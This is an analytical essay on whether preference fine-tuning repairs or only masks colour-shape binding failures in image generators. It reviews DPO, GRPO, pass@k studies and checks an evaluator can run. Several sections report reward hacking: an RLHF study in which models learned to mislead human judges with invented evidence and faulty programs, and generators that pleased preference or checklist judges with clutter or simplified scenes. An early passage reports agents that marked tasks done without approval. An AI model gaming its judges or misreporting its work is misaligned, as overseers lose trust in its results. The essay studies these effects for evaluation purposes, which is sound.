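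The most practical sign of an intent-following failure is that it goes away when the user's wishes are stated more clearly. In TiGanEval, the leading models left 40% of the requirements that the user complained about unfixed through the next two submissions. The same models met 84% of those requirements when the full instruction stated the rule. One complaint described a program that failed to return a network connection, while the full instruction listed every situation in which the program had to close it. The full instruction did more than clarify the same wish, because it supplied what the agent would otherwise have had to infer, as prompt rewriting did in the dice problem. The reminder that helped GPT-5.4 mini is better evidence because it did not specify which instruction to ignore.

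Some failures that look like a matter of intent persist despite explicit instructions or objections. Codex still wrote worse code after buggy examples even when the prompt told it to write correct code. Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept asking for confirmation, or marking tasks as done without approval, after developers had repeatedly objected. A coding agent can easily refrain from asking for confirmation, so the more likely explanation is a habit from training that a sentence in the prompt is too weak to override.

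## What preference fine-tuning can and cannot change

When a sentence in the prompt can't override a habit from training, developers can change the model's weights, usually through preference fine-tuning. A short formula for the ideal result of this training shows which failures it can fix and which it can't.

### The ideal result

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pictures for the same prompt, then adjust the generator so that its pictures get higher rewards, while keeping it close to the original model. A judge's scores can also be used directly as the reward.

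Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer picture w to picture l depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

When developers adjust the generator, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

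Here p is the model in training, p_ref is a frozen copy of the original, and KL measures how much their probabilities differ. The number β sets the price of moving away. As *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, one distribution maximises this expression:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

In the ideal model, each output's probability is its probability before fine-tuning, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for all outputs to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the odds between two of them. Those odds change only if the two outputs have different rewards.

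### The red cube and the blue sphere

Suppose the judge gives a reward of 1 to a picture with the right pairing and 0 to any other. If β is 0.2, ideal training multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/0.2), or about 148.

| Success before | Odds before | Odds after | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 7.8 to 1 | 89% |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 67 | 1.5% |
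| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An evaluator who generated ten pictures with each of the last three models would most likely see no success from any of them. After the same training, one would be right most of the time, while the other two would still appear unable to do the task. Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the success rate of the model that starts at 0.01% to 69%. But no value of β helps the model that is never right, because any number times zero is zero. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) concludes from this that preference training amplifies the original model's abilities but doesn't add new ones.

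If the judge can't tell which colour belongs to which shape, it gives the right picture and the colour-swapped one the same reward, so training doesn't change the odds between them. The success rate can still rise. Suppose a generator draws the right pairing 5% of the time, swaps the colours 45% of the time, and leaves out an object the other 50% of the time. A judge that only checks for both shapes and both colours gives a reward of 1 to the first two kinds of picture and 0 to the third. After ideal training, the generator almost never leaves out an object. It draws the right pairing 10% of the time, twice as often as before, but it still swaps the colours nine times as often as it gets them right.

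### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same target but skips the reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives

r(x) = β log[p*(x)/p_ref(x)] + β log Z

So any trained model implies a reward, which is high for the outputs it has made more likely than the original did. Nobody can calculate Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible picture. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z drops out of the difference. Making the judge's actual choices as probable as possible then means minimising this loss:

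loss = −log σ(β log[p(w)/p_ref(w)] − β log[p(l)/p_ref(l)])

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred picture becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss at β = 0.2 falls to 0.56. It falls by the same amount if the preferred picture stays equally likely and the rejected one becomes a quarter as likely. The loss can even fall while both pictures become less likely, so DPO doesn't guarantee that the model draws the preferred picture more often.

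Language models can calculate the probability of a sentence word by word, but diffusion models can't easily calculate the probability of a picture because they generate it in many steps. The version of DPO that Liang and colleagues describe for diffusion models therefore adds noise to both pictures and compares how well the trained model and the frozen copy predict that noise. The loss falls when the trained model improves on the copy more for the preferred picture than for the rejected one.

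Group-based reinforcement learning uses scores instead of pairs. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces a group of outputs for one prompt, and each output gets an "advantage":

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one picture in a group of four is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the other three have advantages of −0.58 each.

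GRPO also needs randomness at every step, so that it has a probability to raise or lower. The usual image samplers have none after the initial noise. An adaptation called Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at each step, which makes training slow. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models* proposes direct group preference optimisation (DGPO), which keeps the ordinary sampler. DGPO splits each group into pictures with above-average and below-average reward, and applies a loss like DPO's to the two sets. It weights each picture by the size of its advantage. The weights in the two sets have the same total, so Z cancels here too.

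### Gains on compositional prompts

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DRM*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward based only on human preferences. They trained the reward model on 1.4 million comparisons in which people picked the better of two pictures. They built it from a diffusion model, so it can also score half-finished pictures, which let them reward the generator at each step. On GenEval, which scores pictures using an object detector combined with CLIP, the generator's attribute binding score rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and its counting score from 0.50 to 0.80.

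This training did not use GenEval's judge, so the result is good evidence that general preferences can improve scores on binding. But some of the gain may come from including both objects more often, because a picture also fails a prompt about two coloured objects if one is missing. The score for drawing two objects without specified colours rose from 0.78 to 0.93. If the model had improved only in this way, its attribute-binding score would have risen from 0.52 to about 0.52 × 0.93/0.78 = 0.62, which accounts for 10 of the 18 points gained. The estimate is rough because the two categories use different prompts.

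DGPO started from the same generator but used GenEval's own judge as the reward. Its attribute binding score rose to 0.91, compared with 0.86 for Flow-GRPO with the same reward, and both methods raised the position score from 0.24 to 0.99. On DrawBench, a separate set of prompts, DGPO improved the scores from two preference models (ImageReward from 0.87 to 1.08, UnifiedReward from 3.33 to 3.60), but two measures of visual quality fell slightly. Because the same judge provided both the reward and the GenEval scores, even gains this large don't show whether the generator has been repaired.

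Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, trained directly against swapped attributes. Their method, BiDPO, takes, for example, a picture of a red ball and a blue cube and contrasts the correct caption with "a blue ball and a red cube". It does the same for an edited picture that fits the other caption. To build the data, they used Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to check the pictures against their captions. "Region-aware" means that the loss gives full weight to the parts of the picture that differ and half weight to the rest.

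They trained SDXL, an older generator, and got very different results on two benchmarks. On T2I-CompBench, where a vision-language model called BLIP answers questions about each coloured object, colour binding rose from 58.9 to 79.4. On GenEval, attribute binding rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. The score for drawing two objects rose from 0.68 to 0.86, which by the same rough calculation would have been enough to raise attribute binding to 0.24. So the GenEval scores are no evidence that the model got better at matching colours to objects. The T2I-CompBench result may also be inflated, because the main text lists that benchmark's test prompts among the sources of training captions, although the appendix lists its training prompts instead.

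BiDPO's ablations are more informative, since all of them use the same benchmark and judge:

| Training on the same dataset | T2I-CompBench colour score |
|---|---|
| None | 58.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct pictures | 58.7 |
| DPO that contrasts pictures | 67.4 |
| DPO that contrasts captions for one picture | 23.3 |
| DPO with both pictures and both captions | 77.0 |
| The same, with region weights | 79.4 |

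Training on correct examples alone had no effect, so the model needed to contrast them with nearly correct ones. Training on contrasting captions for a single picture ruined the generator, plausibly because a model can lower the DPO loss just by getting worse at drawing from the rejected caption. When the training set includes both pictures, each caption is right for one of them, so the model has to stay good at drawing from both.

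Liu, Peng and colleagues also report large gains on GenEval 2 for another generator, SD3-Medium, whose score on prompts with seven requirements rose from 0% to 14.2%. However, the scores before and after training probably come from different judges. The scores before training are all multiples of 2%, as they would be in Kamath and colleagues' human study, which had 50 pictures for each prompt length. Fifty pictures can't produce a score of 14.2%, so the scores after training probably come from the benchmark's more lenient automatic judge.

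*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) improved image generators without using a reward. A vision-language model criticises a picture and rewrites the prompt to correct the fault. A copy of the generator receives the rewritten prompt, while the generator itself still receives the original prompt and is trained towards the copy's behaviour. Qwen-Image-2512 rose from 0.747 to 0.808 on GenEval with Qwen as the critic, and to 0.882 with the stronger GPT-5.6-Luna. A newer model, Qwen-Image-2.1, rose from 13.3 to 40.4 on GenEval 2's automatic score after only 150 updates.

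This method teaches the generator to do from a short request what it could already do from a fuller one. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from capability the generator already had, although the critic may also supply steps that the generator could not work out. Scores fell by 1 to 4 points out of 100 on prompts that the original model had handled well.

### Where real training departs from the formula

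The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them. Training a generator on the red cube and blue sphere may therefore change what it draws for a green cone and a yellow cylinder, even if it never got that pairing right before. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training a language model on a single maths problem improved its results on many others. According to the paper, this suggests that the ability was already there, because one problem contains almost no new knowledge.

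Developers can repeat the training with the trained model frozen as the new reference. The generator that went from 0.01% to 1.5% in the first round then reaches 69% in the second. A judge that gives partial credit can also help a model get started. A model that never colours all five objects in a scene correctly may often get two right, and learning to do that reliably makes three more likely.

In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct could not fully solve any problem in one family of puzzles, even with 128 tries at each. After staged reinforcement learning on 742 such puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. This is consistent with the mathematics, because a model that fails 128 times may still have a very small chance of success. But an evaluator who had treated those failures as proof of a capability limit would have been wrong about what training could do.

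Real training can also fall short of the formula because it learns only from the outputs it samples. With 24 pictures per group, a generator that succeeds 5% of the time produces at least one correct picture in 71% of groups. At a success rate of 0.01%, that happens in about one group in 400. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that in groups with no correct output, every output has the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

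### New abilities or sharper ones?

Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. Most of the evidence comes from language models doing maths and programming, where a program can check each answer and supply the reward. The main measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k tries. If training only makes existing successes more frequent, pass@1 should rise while pass@k for large k stays about the same.

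*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, code and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but the originals overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 tries (pass@256).

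Suppose, for example, that the original model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, though, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the originals' success. Yue and colleagues took the hardest problems that an original model had solved in a set of school maths questions and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one correct answer had valid reasoning. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, produced a model that beat its original at every number of tries. This suggests that the limit comes from a model learning only from its own attempts.

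The formula does not predict the fall in pass@256, however. With a reward for correct answers, ideal training never lowers the odds of success on any problem. In the invented example, it would raise the 2% success rate to 75%. Sampling is one likely reason for the difference. Yue and colleagues used 8 answers per problem in their own training runs, and when a model has a 2% success rate on a problem, 85% of such groups contain no correct answer. Training on other problems can then make the rare solution even less likely.

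Several newer results agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the original version of a small model could solve, within 64 tries, all 29 problems that the model got right only after training. This is a weak test of the original model's limits, because it solved those problems 23.5% of the time on average. The same paper found that longer training produced a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

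In contrast, *KARL* (2026) trained an agent that scored higher with its best of two attempts than the original did with its best of sixteen. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning only sharpened the model when it followed fine-tuning on worked solutions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretrained model. These are real gains in what a model can reach with a modest number of tries, but neither result extends to the hundreds of tries at which some of Yue and colleagues' original models outperformed the trained versions.

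Cai and colleagues used repeated sampling to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. They did this three times for each of five models. Average pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries, rose by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the originals had failed in all 256 tries.

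Some of this gain comes from the worked solutions, which partly fits Yue and colleagues' findings about distillation. The original models may also have been capable of more than the test showed. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved none of the 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, on its first try, although DeepSeek had reported 86% for it on the same problems. The test may have cut off the model's long answers, in which case training could have raised the score by teaching the model to answer within the limit.

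In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what training had changed in Qwen3-4B-Base, whose score on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced only 4% of the tokens and raised the original model's score to 18.4%. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised its score to 13.2%.

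The original model could evidently do most of the reasoning if something else made a few decisions for it. Zhang, Lu and colleagues got no consistent gain on these problems from a sampling method that favours outputs to which the original model already gives high probability. The trained model had learned to make some choices that the original would seldom have made, so "sharpening" doesn't quite describe what training did. The mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, against 61.4% for the trained model, so accuracy can improve with less loss of variety.

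Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no single answer because the result depends on the model's state before training. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can amplify them. If it has every component skill but never puts them together, the problem is composition. If it lacks the components, it must acquire them first. In experiments with three small language models, Qu found that some could perform every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution for it to reward. A modest number of worked examples of the whole task made the same training effective.

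A generator that can draw red things, blue things, cubes and spheres may still never pair two colours with two shapes as requested. Rewarding only fully correct pictures would then teach it very little, and it would need examples of correct pairings or credit for partial success. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium already got 52% of GenEval's attribute-binding pictures right before training, so it was not in that position overall. But that average may include prompts it never got right. An evaluator would need many pretraining-baseline pictures for each prompt to tell whether fine-tuning had taught the model new pairings or made it more reliable at pairings it could already sometimes draw.

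## Repair or masking: the argument and the test

Fine-tuning may teach a generator only the pairings in its training data. After training on red cubes and blue spheres, it may still swap the colours of a teal cone and an orange cylinder. Fine-tuning *repairs* a binding failure if the model afterwards also succeeds on new combinations and larger scenes, and *masks* the failure if the score rises while the underlying limit remains.

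Campbell and colleagues give a reason to expect masking. They argue that if further training on scenes with many objects eliminated binding errors, it would do so by eliminating compositional codes, which use the same representation of red for every red object. As a result, the model would generalise less well.

### The argument and its weak points

Campbell and colleagues make this case in a few sentences, as an implication of their theory, and they did not fine-tune a model to test it. Spelled out, it has three premises:

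1. Binding errors come from interference between codes that several objects share.
2. Training that removes the errors, without teaching the model to process objects one at a time, must replace the shared codes with a dedicated code for each combination.
3. Dedicated codes do not generalise to combinations the model has not met.

If all three are true, such training masks the limit.

Interference explains many binding errors, but not all. When the fault is in the readout, training can remove errors without changing the codes, as it did with the matrix added between CLIP's two encoders.

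The word "must" in the second premise is harder to defend, and Campbell and colleagues mention an exception. Some networks have object slots, which store each object separately. Every slot can use the same code for "red", but the red in the cube's slot can't get attached to the sphere. Slots had improved visual reasoning in smaller systems without step-by-step processing, but when Campbell and colleagues wrote, nobody had built them into a model as large as the leading ones. Developers normally design slots into a network from the start, so this exception doesn't show that fine-tuning could produce them.

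The position indices that *Visual symbolic mechanisms* found are a more serious problem for the premise, because vision-language models already have them. Fine-tuning might make the indices of similar objects more distinct, so that the model makes fewer errors while still using the same "red" for every red thing. A defender of the argument could reply that indices also get harder to tell apart as a scene fills up, so the limit would only move from, say, five objects to eight. But a model that can handle larger scenes, with any combination of features, has been at least partly repaired.

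The third premise is true of a model that has only dedicated codes. A model could also keep its shared codes and add dedicated ones for the combinations it meets in training. Its performance on new combinations would stay the same. Adding dedicated codes might still be enough for some purposes. Eight colours and eight shapes make only 64 combinations, so a developer could train on all of them. But 1,000 kinds of object, each with two of 50 possible attributes, make more than a million combinations.

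### Training a model to point

Humans avoid binding errors by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested whether vision-language models could learn to do something similar. They trained models to "point", or write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering.

They first checked that the models' codes were compositional. For every combination of four colours and four letters, they averaged Qwen2.5-VL-7B's representations of a single object over 81 positions, much as Savietto and colleagues did, and measured how similar the averages were. The similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from a compositional code and at 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, in which each combination is similar only to itself.

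The second figure is not a sign of conjunctive coding. If objects that share one feature count as half similar, a perfectly compositional code would also have a correlation of 0.63 with the conjunctive pattern, because each combination is most similar to itself in both patterns. Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B also fitted the compositional pattern better, though Gemma's correlation with it was only 0.62.

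The researchers then had Qwen search for a target among 49 other objects. Its attention, meaning the weight it gave to each part of the picture, went mainly to objects that shared the target's colour or shape. This supports the premise that interference causes the errors.

Next they fine-tuned copies of the model in two ways. One copy learned to give the answer immediately. The other learned to point to the objects first. Both then faced scenes unlike those in training:

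| Task | Training scenes | Test scenes | Answering directly | Pointing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a coloured letter among 50 objects | One target or none | 1 to 50 targets | Nearly perfect with one target, but failed to generalise to more | Generalised |
| Count coloured shapes | Up to 10 objects | 11 to 15 objects | Fell to 0% | Generalised well |
| Count things in photographs | 1 to 10 | 11 to 15 | Generalised poorly | Generalised better |

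In the photographs, both copies had trouble even with the numbers they had trained on. The main text gives the training range for the coloured shapes as 5 to 10 objects, while the appendix gives it as 6 to 10. The test scenes had more than 10 objects, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the result.

The model that answered directly still failed with longer prompts. The extra writing alone did not explain why pointing worked. The researchers trained other copies to write a row of dots before answering, to describe the objects without coordinates, or to give each object's coordinates after its description, but putting the coordinates immediately before the description worked best. The original model counted very badly when the researchers merely asked it to point, so a better prompt could not easily bring out this ability.

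After learning to point, Qwen also gave more attention to the target and much less to the distractors. The researchers studied the process more closely in Molmo-7B, whose developers had already trained it to point. Its attention moved from object to object as it wrote their coordinates, although its training had not specified where it should attend. When the researchers replaced its attention to one object with its attention to a later one, it continued from the later object and skipped those in between, so the written coordinates came with a real search through the objects one at a time.

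### What the pointing experiment leaves open

These results show that step-by-step processing can help models generalise. They are weaker evidence that training without it produces dedicated codes.

The 0% score is less informative than it looks, because the model that answered directly never saw a correct answer above 10 in training. It may have learned that the answer is always at most 10, which would guarantee failure on larger scenes however well it saw the objects. The model that pointed had an advantage because its training answers numbered the objects as they listed them, so it only had to copy the last number to give the total.

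The search task is a better test of binding, but its results don't fit the idea of dedicated codes very well. Training used six target combinations, such as a grey F. According to the appendix, all the test scenes, including those with a single target, used ten other combinations. If so, the model that answered directly was nearly perfect on targets it had not trained on, and dedicated codes for the original six would not explain that.

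A shortcut would explain both this success and the later failure. When the target is a grey F, the distractors are grey T's and blue F's, so a scene with one target nearly always contains exactly one object unlike all the others. A model could learn to look for the odd one out and ignore the combination in the question. This strategy works equally well for a new target but fails when there are 30 targets, even though a target should then be easier to find. Haputhanthri and colleagues also conclude that the model exploited regularities in the training scenes, though they do not identify this one.

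The test combinations were also new only as targets. A sample training answer in the paper lists several blue F's as distractors, and a blue F is one of the ten test targets. A stricter experiment would keep the test combinations out of the training pictures altogether.

Haputhanthri and colleagues measured the models' codes before fine-tuning but not after it, so we don't know whether the model that answered directly had replaced its shared codes or whether the model that pointed had kept them. Repeating the single-letter measurement on both copies would test the second premise directly.

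All this training was supervised, with the models imitating correct answers and lists of coordinates generated by a program. Preference fine-tuning might not produce the same behaviour. The original model was so bad at counting by pointing that a judge would rarely have had a good attempt to reward, so developers would probably need to supply some worked examples first. If the judge checked only the final answer, the model could also earn full marks in the training scenes by looking for the odd one out, which takes much less writing. Haputhanthri and colleagues leave open how to teach step-by-step attention for a wide range of tasks. They cite two 2025 papers that use rewards to train visual reasoning, *Ground-R1* and *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*.

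### Reward-trained generators on objects they had not practised

There is some evidence on how reward training generalises in image generators. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval-style prompts about 60 kinds of object, with GenEval's detector as the judge, and tested it on 20 other kinds. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) used the same kind of split with another generator, FUDOKI. These are the scores on the objects left out of training:

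| | Stable Diffusion, before | After | FUDOKI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Attribute binding | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Position | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Overall | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.77 |

This is evidence against the simplest form of masking. If a generator had learned a separate code for each coloured object it practised during reward training, it would have improved little on objects it had not practised. Neither method teaches the generator to draw objects one at a time. It removes noise from the whole picture at each of many steps.

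Some of the gain in attribute binding may again come from including both objects more often. For Stable Diffusion, that alone would have raised the score to about 0.47 × 0.94/0.73 = 0.61. The actual score was 0.77, so the model probably also improved at pairing colours with objects. The same estimate for FUDOKI gives 0.95, well above its actual score of 0.76, so better inclusion could account for its whole gain.

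Some of the improvement was specific to the training task. When Liu and colleagues trained the generator to draw two to four objects, its success rate at drawing five or six rose from 13% to 48%, a large gain, though it still failed more than half the time. They also tested their main GenEval-trained model on T2I-CompBench++, which uses different objects and scoring. Its colour score rose only from 0.80 to 0.84, closing about a fifth of the gap to a perfect score, and its texture score fell slightly. On GenEval's attribute binding, scored by the same judge used in training, it had closed about 70% of the gap.

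These results look like a partial repair. We can't tell from them whether it reduced interference, because neither study compared scenes whose objects shared features with equally large scenes whose objects did not.

### Memorised combinations

A score can rise in several ways without a repair, and each leaves different evidence. If a model has memorised combinations, it should do well on those and no better than before on the rest. CLIP seems to have memorised many combinations, though in its original training rather than in fine-tuning. The models that answered directly in the pointing experiment also learned something narrow, but it was probably a shortcut or a range of answers rather than specific combinations.

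There is therefore little evidence that preference fine-tuning produces memorised combinations, and the results on unpractised objects count against this claim. Memorisation remains a risk when the training prompts are few and repetitive, and an evaluator who tests with the same prompts would not notice it.

### Outputs that please the judge

Training can also teach a model to give wrong answers that a judge accepts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference fine-tuning. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

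After training, people approved of the story answers 6 or 9 percentage points more often, depending on the reward model, and of the programs 14 points more often, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With one reward model, people accepted wrong story answers 65% of the time, up from 41%. The model had learned to invent or select evidence for its wrong answers. Training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, and the trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

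Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, though the average story had about 5,000. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model's input didn't include any of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded.

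Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories off again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part of the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, where the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the prompts.

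The original study is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training with human feedback, but the faults that Chandna and colleagues found make it a useful illustration of masking. In most cases the model could not have determined the right answer, and the judge could not have recognised it. Training then improved persuasiveness, the only thing the reward measured. A generator that cannot keep colours with their shapes is in much the same position when the judge training it cannot see which colour goes where.

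Image models show related effects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro using HPS, a model of human preferences, as the reward. Its HPS score rose and its pictures became more vivid, but its scores for including the right objects and matching the prompt fell. Results for prompt consistency on a separate benchmark were mixed. The smaller version of the generator improved from 0.24 to 0.30, while the larger one fell from 0.43 to 0.42.

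Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, saw something similar in FLUX.2-dev, a much stronger generator. When they trained it only to satisfy a preference model, the reward kept rising, but image quality levelled off and then fell. The trained generator added generic decoration and sometimes left out requested content. An AI judge preferred even its best version to the original in only 51% of comparisons. The preference model had learned from about five million human votes, so a lack of data was probably not the main problem.

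A judge that checks the prompt item by item can also reward images that break the prompt. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. A generator trained on preferences and a checklist of requested items drew the steam but also added a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that such additions make the requested items easier for the judge to recognise.

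### Simpler scenes

A generator can also raise its score by drawing scenes that mostly avoid the difficulty. Hong and colleagues trained one version of Janus-Pro using an object detector and another using a model that judges whether a picture fits its prompt. Both versions drew simpler pictures with the objects in the centre, which matched their prompts better but were less varied and less realistic. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev only on the checklist of requested content, its pictures lost detail and left out some of the style and scenery users had asked for. The trained model beat the original in 37% of comparisons.

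GenEval scores can fail to show a large drop in picture quality. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with and without a penalty that keeps the model close to the original. Both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval. On a separate set of prompts, measured picture quality fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with the penalty and to 2.77 without it. When they trained on a preference model without the penalty, quality held up but variety collapsed, and different starting noise gave almost the same picture.

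Simplifying can be a sensible way to satisfy a request, such as drawing a red cube and a blue sphere far apart on a plain floor when the user asks only for those two objects. It becomes masking when the user asks for the same objects on a cluttered workbench and the generator either removes the clutter or swaps the colours again.

### Fine-tuning that strengthened an existing mechanism

Fine-tuning can also improve binding by strengthening the method a model already uses. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied language models that read where seven objects were ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q...") and had to say what one box contained. Llama-7B got 66% right, while guessing among the seven objects would give 14%. Two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic, one by other researchers and one by Prakash and colleagues,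 each got 82%.

Prakash and colleagues switched off all but 72 of Llama-7B's attention heads, the small components that move information between words, and the model still did the task as well as it had with all of them. Some of these 72 heads find the position where the text mentioned the right object, others pass that position along, and the last group uses it to fetch the object's name.

The same 72 heads accounted for most of the fine-tuned models' performance. On their own they got 73% and 72% right, more than the whole original model. The fine-tuned models also used additional heads, about 175 in all, but these did the same jobs. To find where the improvement came from, the researchers gave the original and a fine-tuned model the same text and copied the outputs of one group of heads from the fine-tuned model into the original. Copying the outputs of the group that fetches the object's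 name was enough to bring the original up to the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

This is a counterexample to the claim that training must replace shared codes with dedicated ones. The arithmetic problems contained no boxes of apples, so the models could not have memorised which object went in which box. They became better at using positions, which work for any object and box.

The study used text, and the fine-tuning that helped was supervised training on arithmetic, so it does not show that preference fine-tuning would help with pictures in the same way. Vicuna, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on users' conversations with a chatbot, scored 67%, almost the same as Llama-7B itself. The task always used seven boxes with a different object in each, so the results also don't show whether the improvement would carry over to longer lists or to objects that are easily confused.

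### Checks after tuning

To test whether fine-tuning has repaired a generator, an evaluator has to choose some combinations before training starts and keep them out of the training data. With eight colours and eight shapes, the evaluator could withhold 16 of the 64 combinations, two for each colour and two for each shape. The generator would still be trained on every colour and every shape. The withheld combinations should not appear anywhere in the training pictures, even in the background.

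Suppose the generator gets 60% of each set right before training. Afterwards it gets 95% right with the practised combinations and 80% with the withheld ones. The practised set has gained 35 points and the withheld set 20, so a little over half of the improvement has carried over. If the withheld set had stayed at 60%, the training would have taught only the practised combinations. Repair is a matter of degree, and measuring it requires the score from before training. With 100 pictures in each test, a rise of 20 points is very unlikely to be chance, but a rise of 5 could easily be.

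Several further checks guard against other explanations:

- **Larger scenes.** If training used two to four objects, the evaluator should test five to eight. The form of the answer must not give the result away, as it did for models that had never been trained to answer "11".
- **Shared features.** The evaluator should compare scenes of the same size with and without shared colours and shapes. Suppose scores rise from 70% to 90% without shared features and from 40% to 60% with them. The generator has improved, but sharing features still costs it 30 points, so there is little sign that interference has lessened.
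- **Easier versions.** A model that can do a task should not fail when it becomes easier in a way that training never included. Adding more targets exposed the shortcut in the search task.
- **Richer scenes.** Asking for the same two objects in a detailed setting shows whether the generator had been avoiding the difficulty. The evaluator should check that the requested setting is there as well as the colours.
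- **A different judge.** People, or a model that played no part in training, should mark the pictures.
- **The original model with help.** If the untrained generator does as well with a reworded prompt that doesn't supply the pairing, it already had the ability, and training only made it easier to bring out.

If these checks are used as rewards, a model can learn to satisfy them just as it learns to satisfy any other judge, so at least one set of prompts and one judge should stay out of training altogether. Ban and colleagues used detectors for garbled text and unwanted photographic realism, two faults that had appeared in training. When they gave the generator a bonus for avoiding the faults, it beat the original in 53% of comparisons. When the detectors could only cancel a reward that a faulty picture would otherwise have earned, it won 63%.

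If the evaluator has access to the model's weights, the codes themselves are worth measuring before and after training. If the score rises but the codes for objects that share a feature end up no more alike than the codes for objects that share none, the model is replacing shared codes with dedicated ones, as Campbell and colleagues' argument predicts. If the codes for objects that share a feature stay more alike and the position indices become more distinct, the evaluator can copy the new indices into the original model. If the original model then improves, that would show that training strengthened the model's own way of keeping objects apart.
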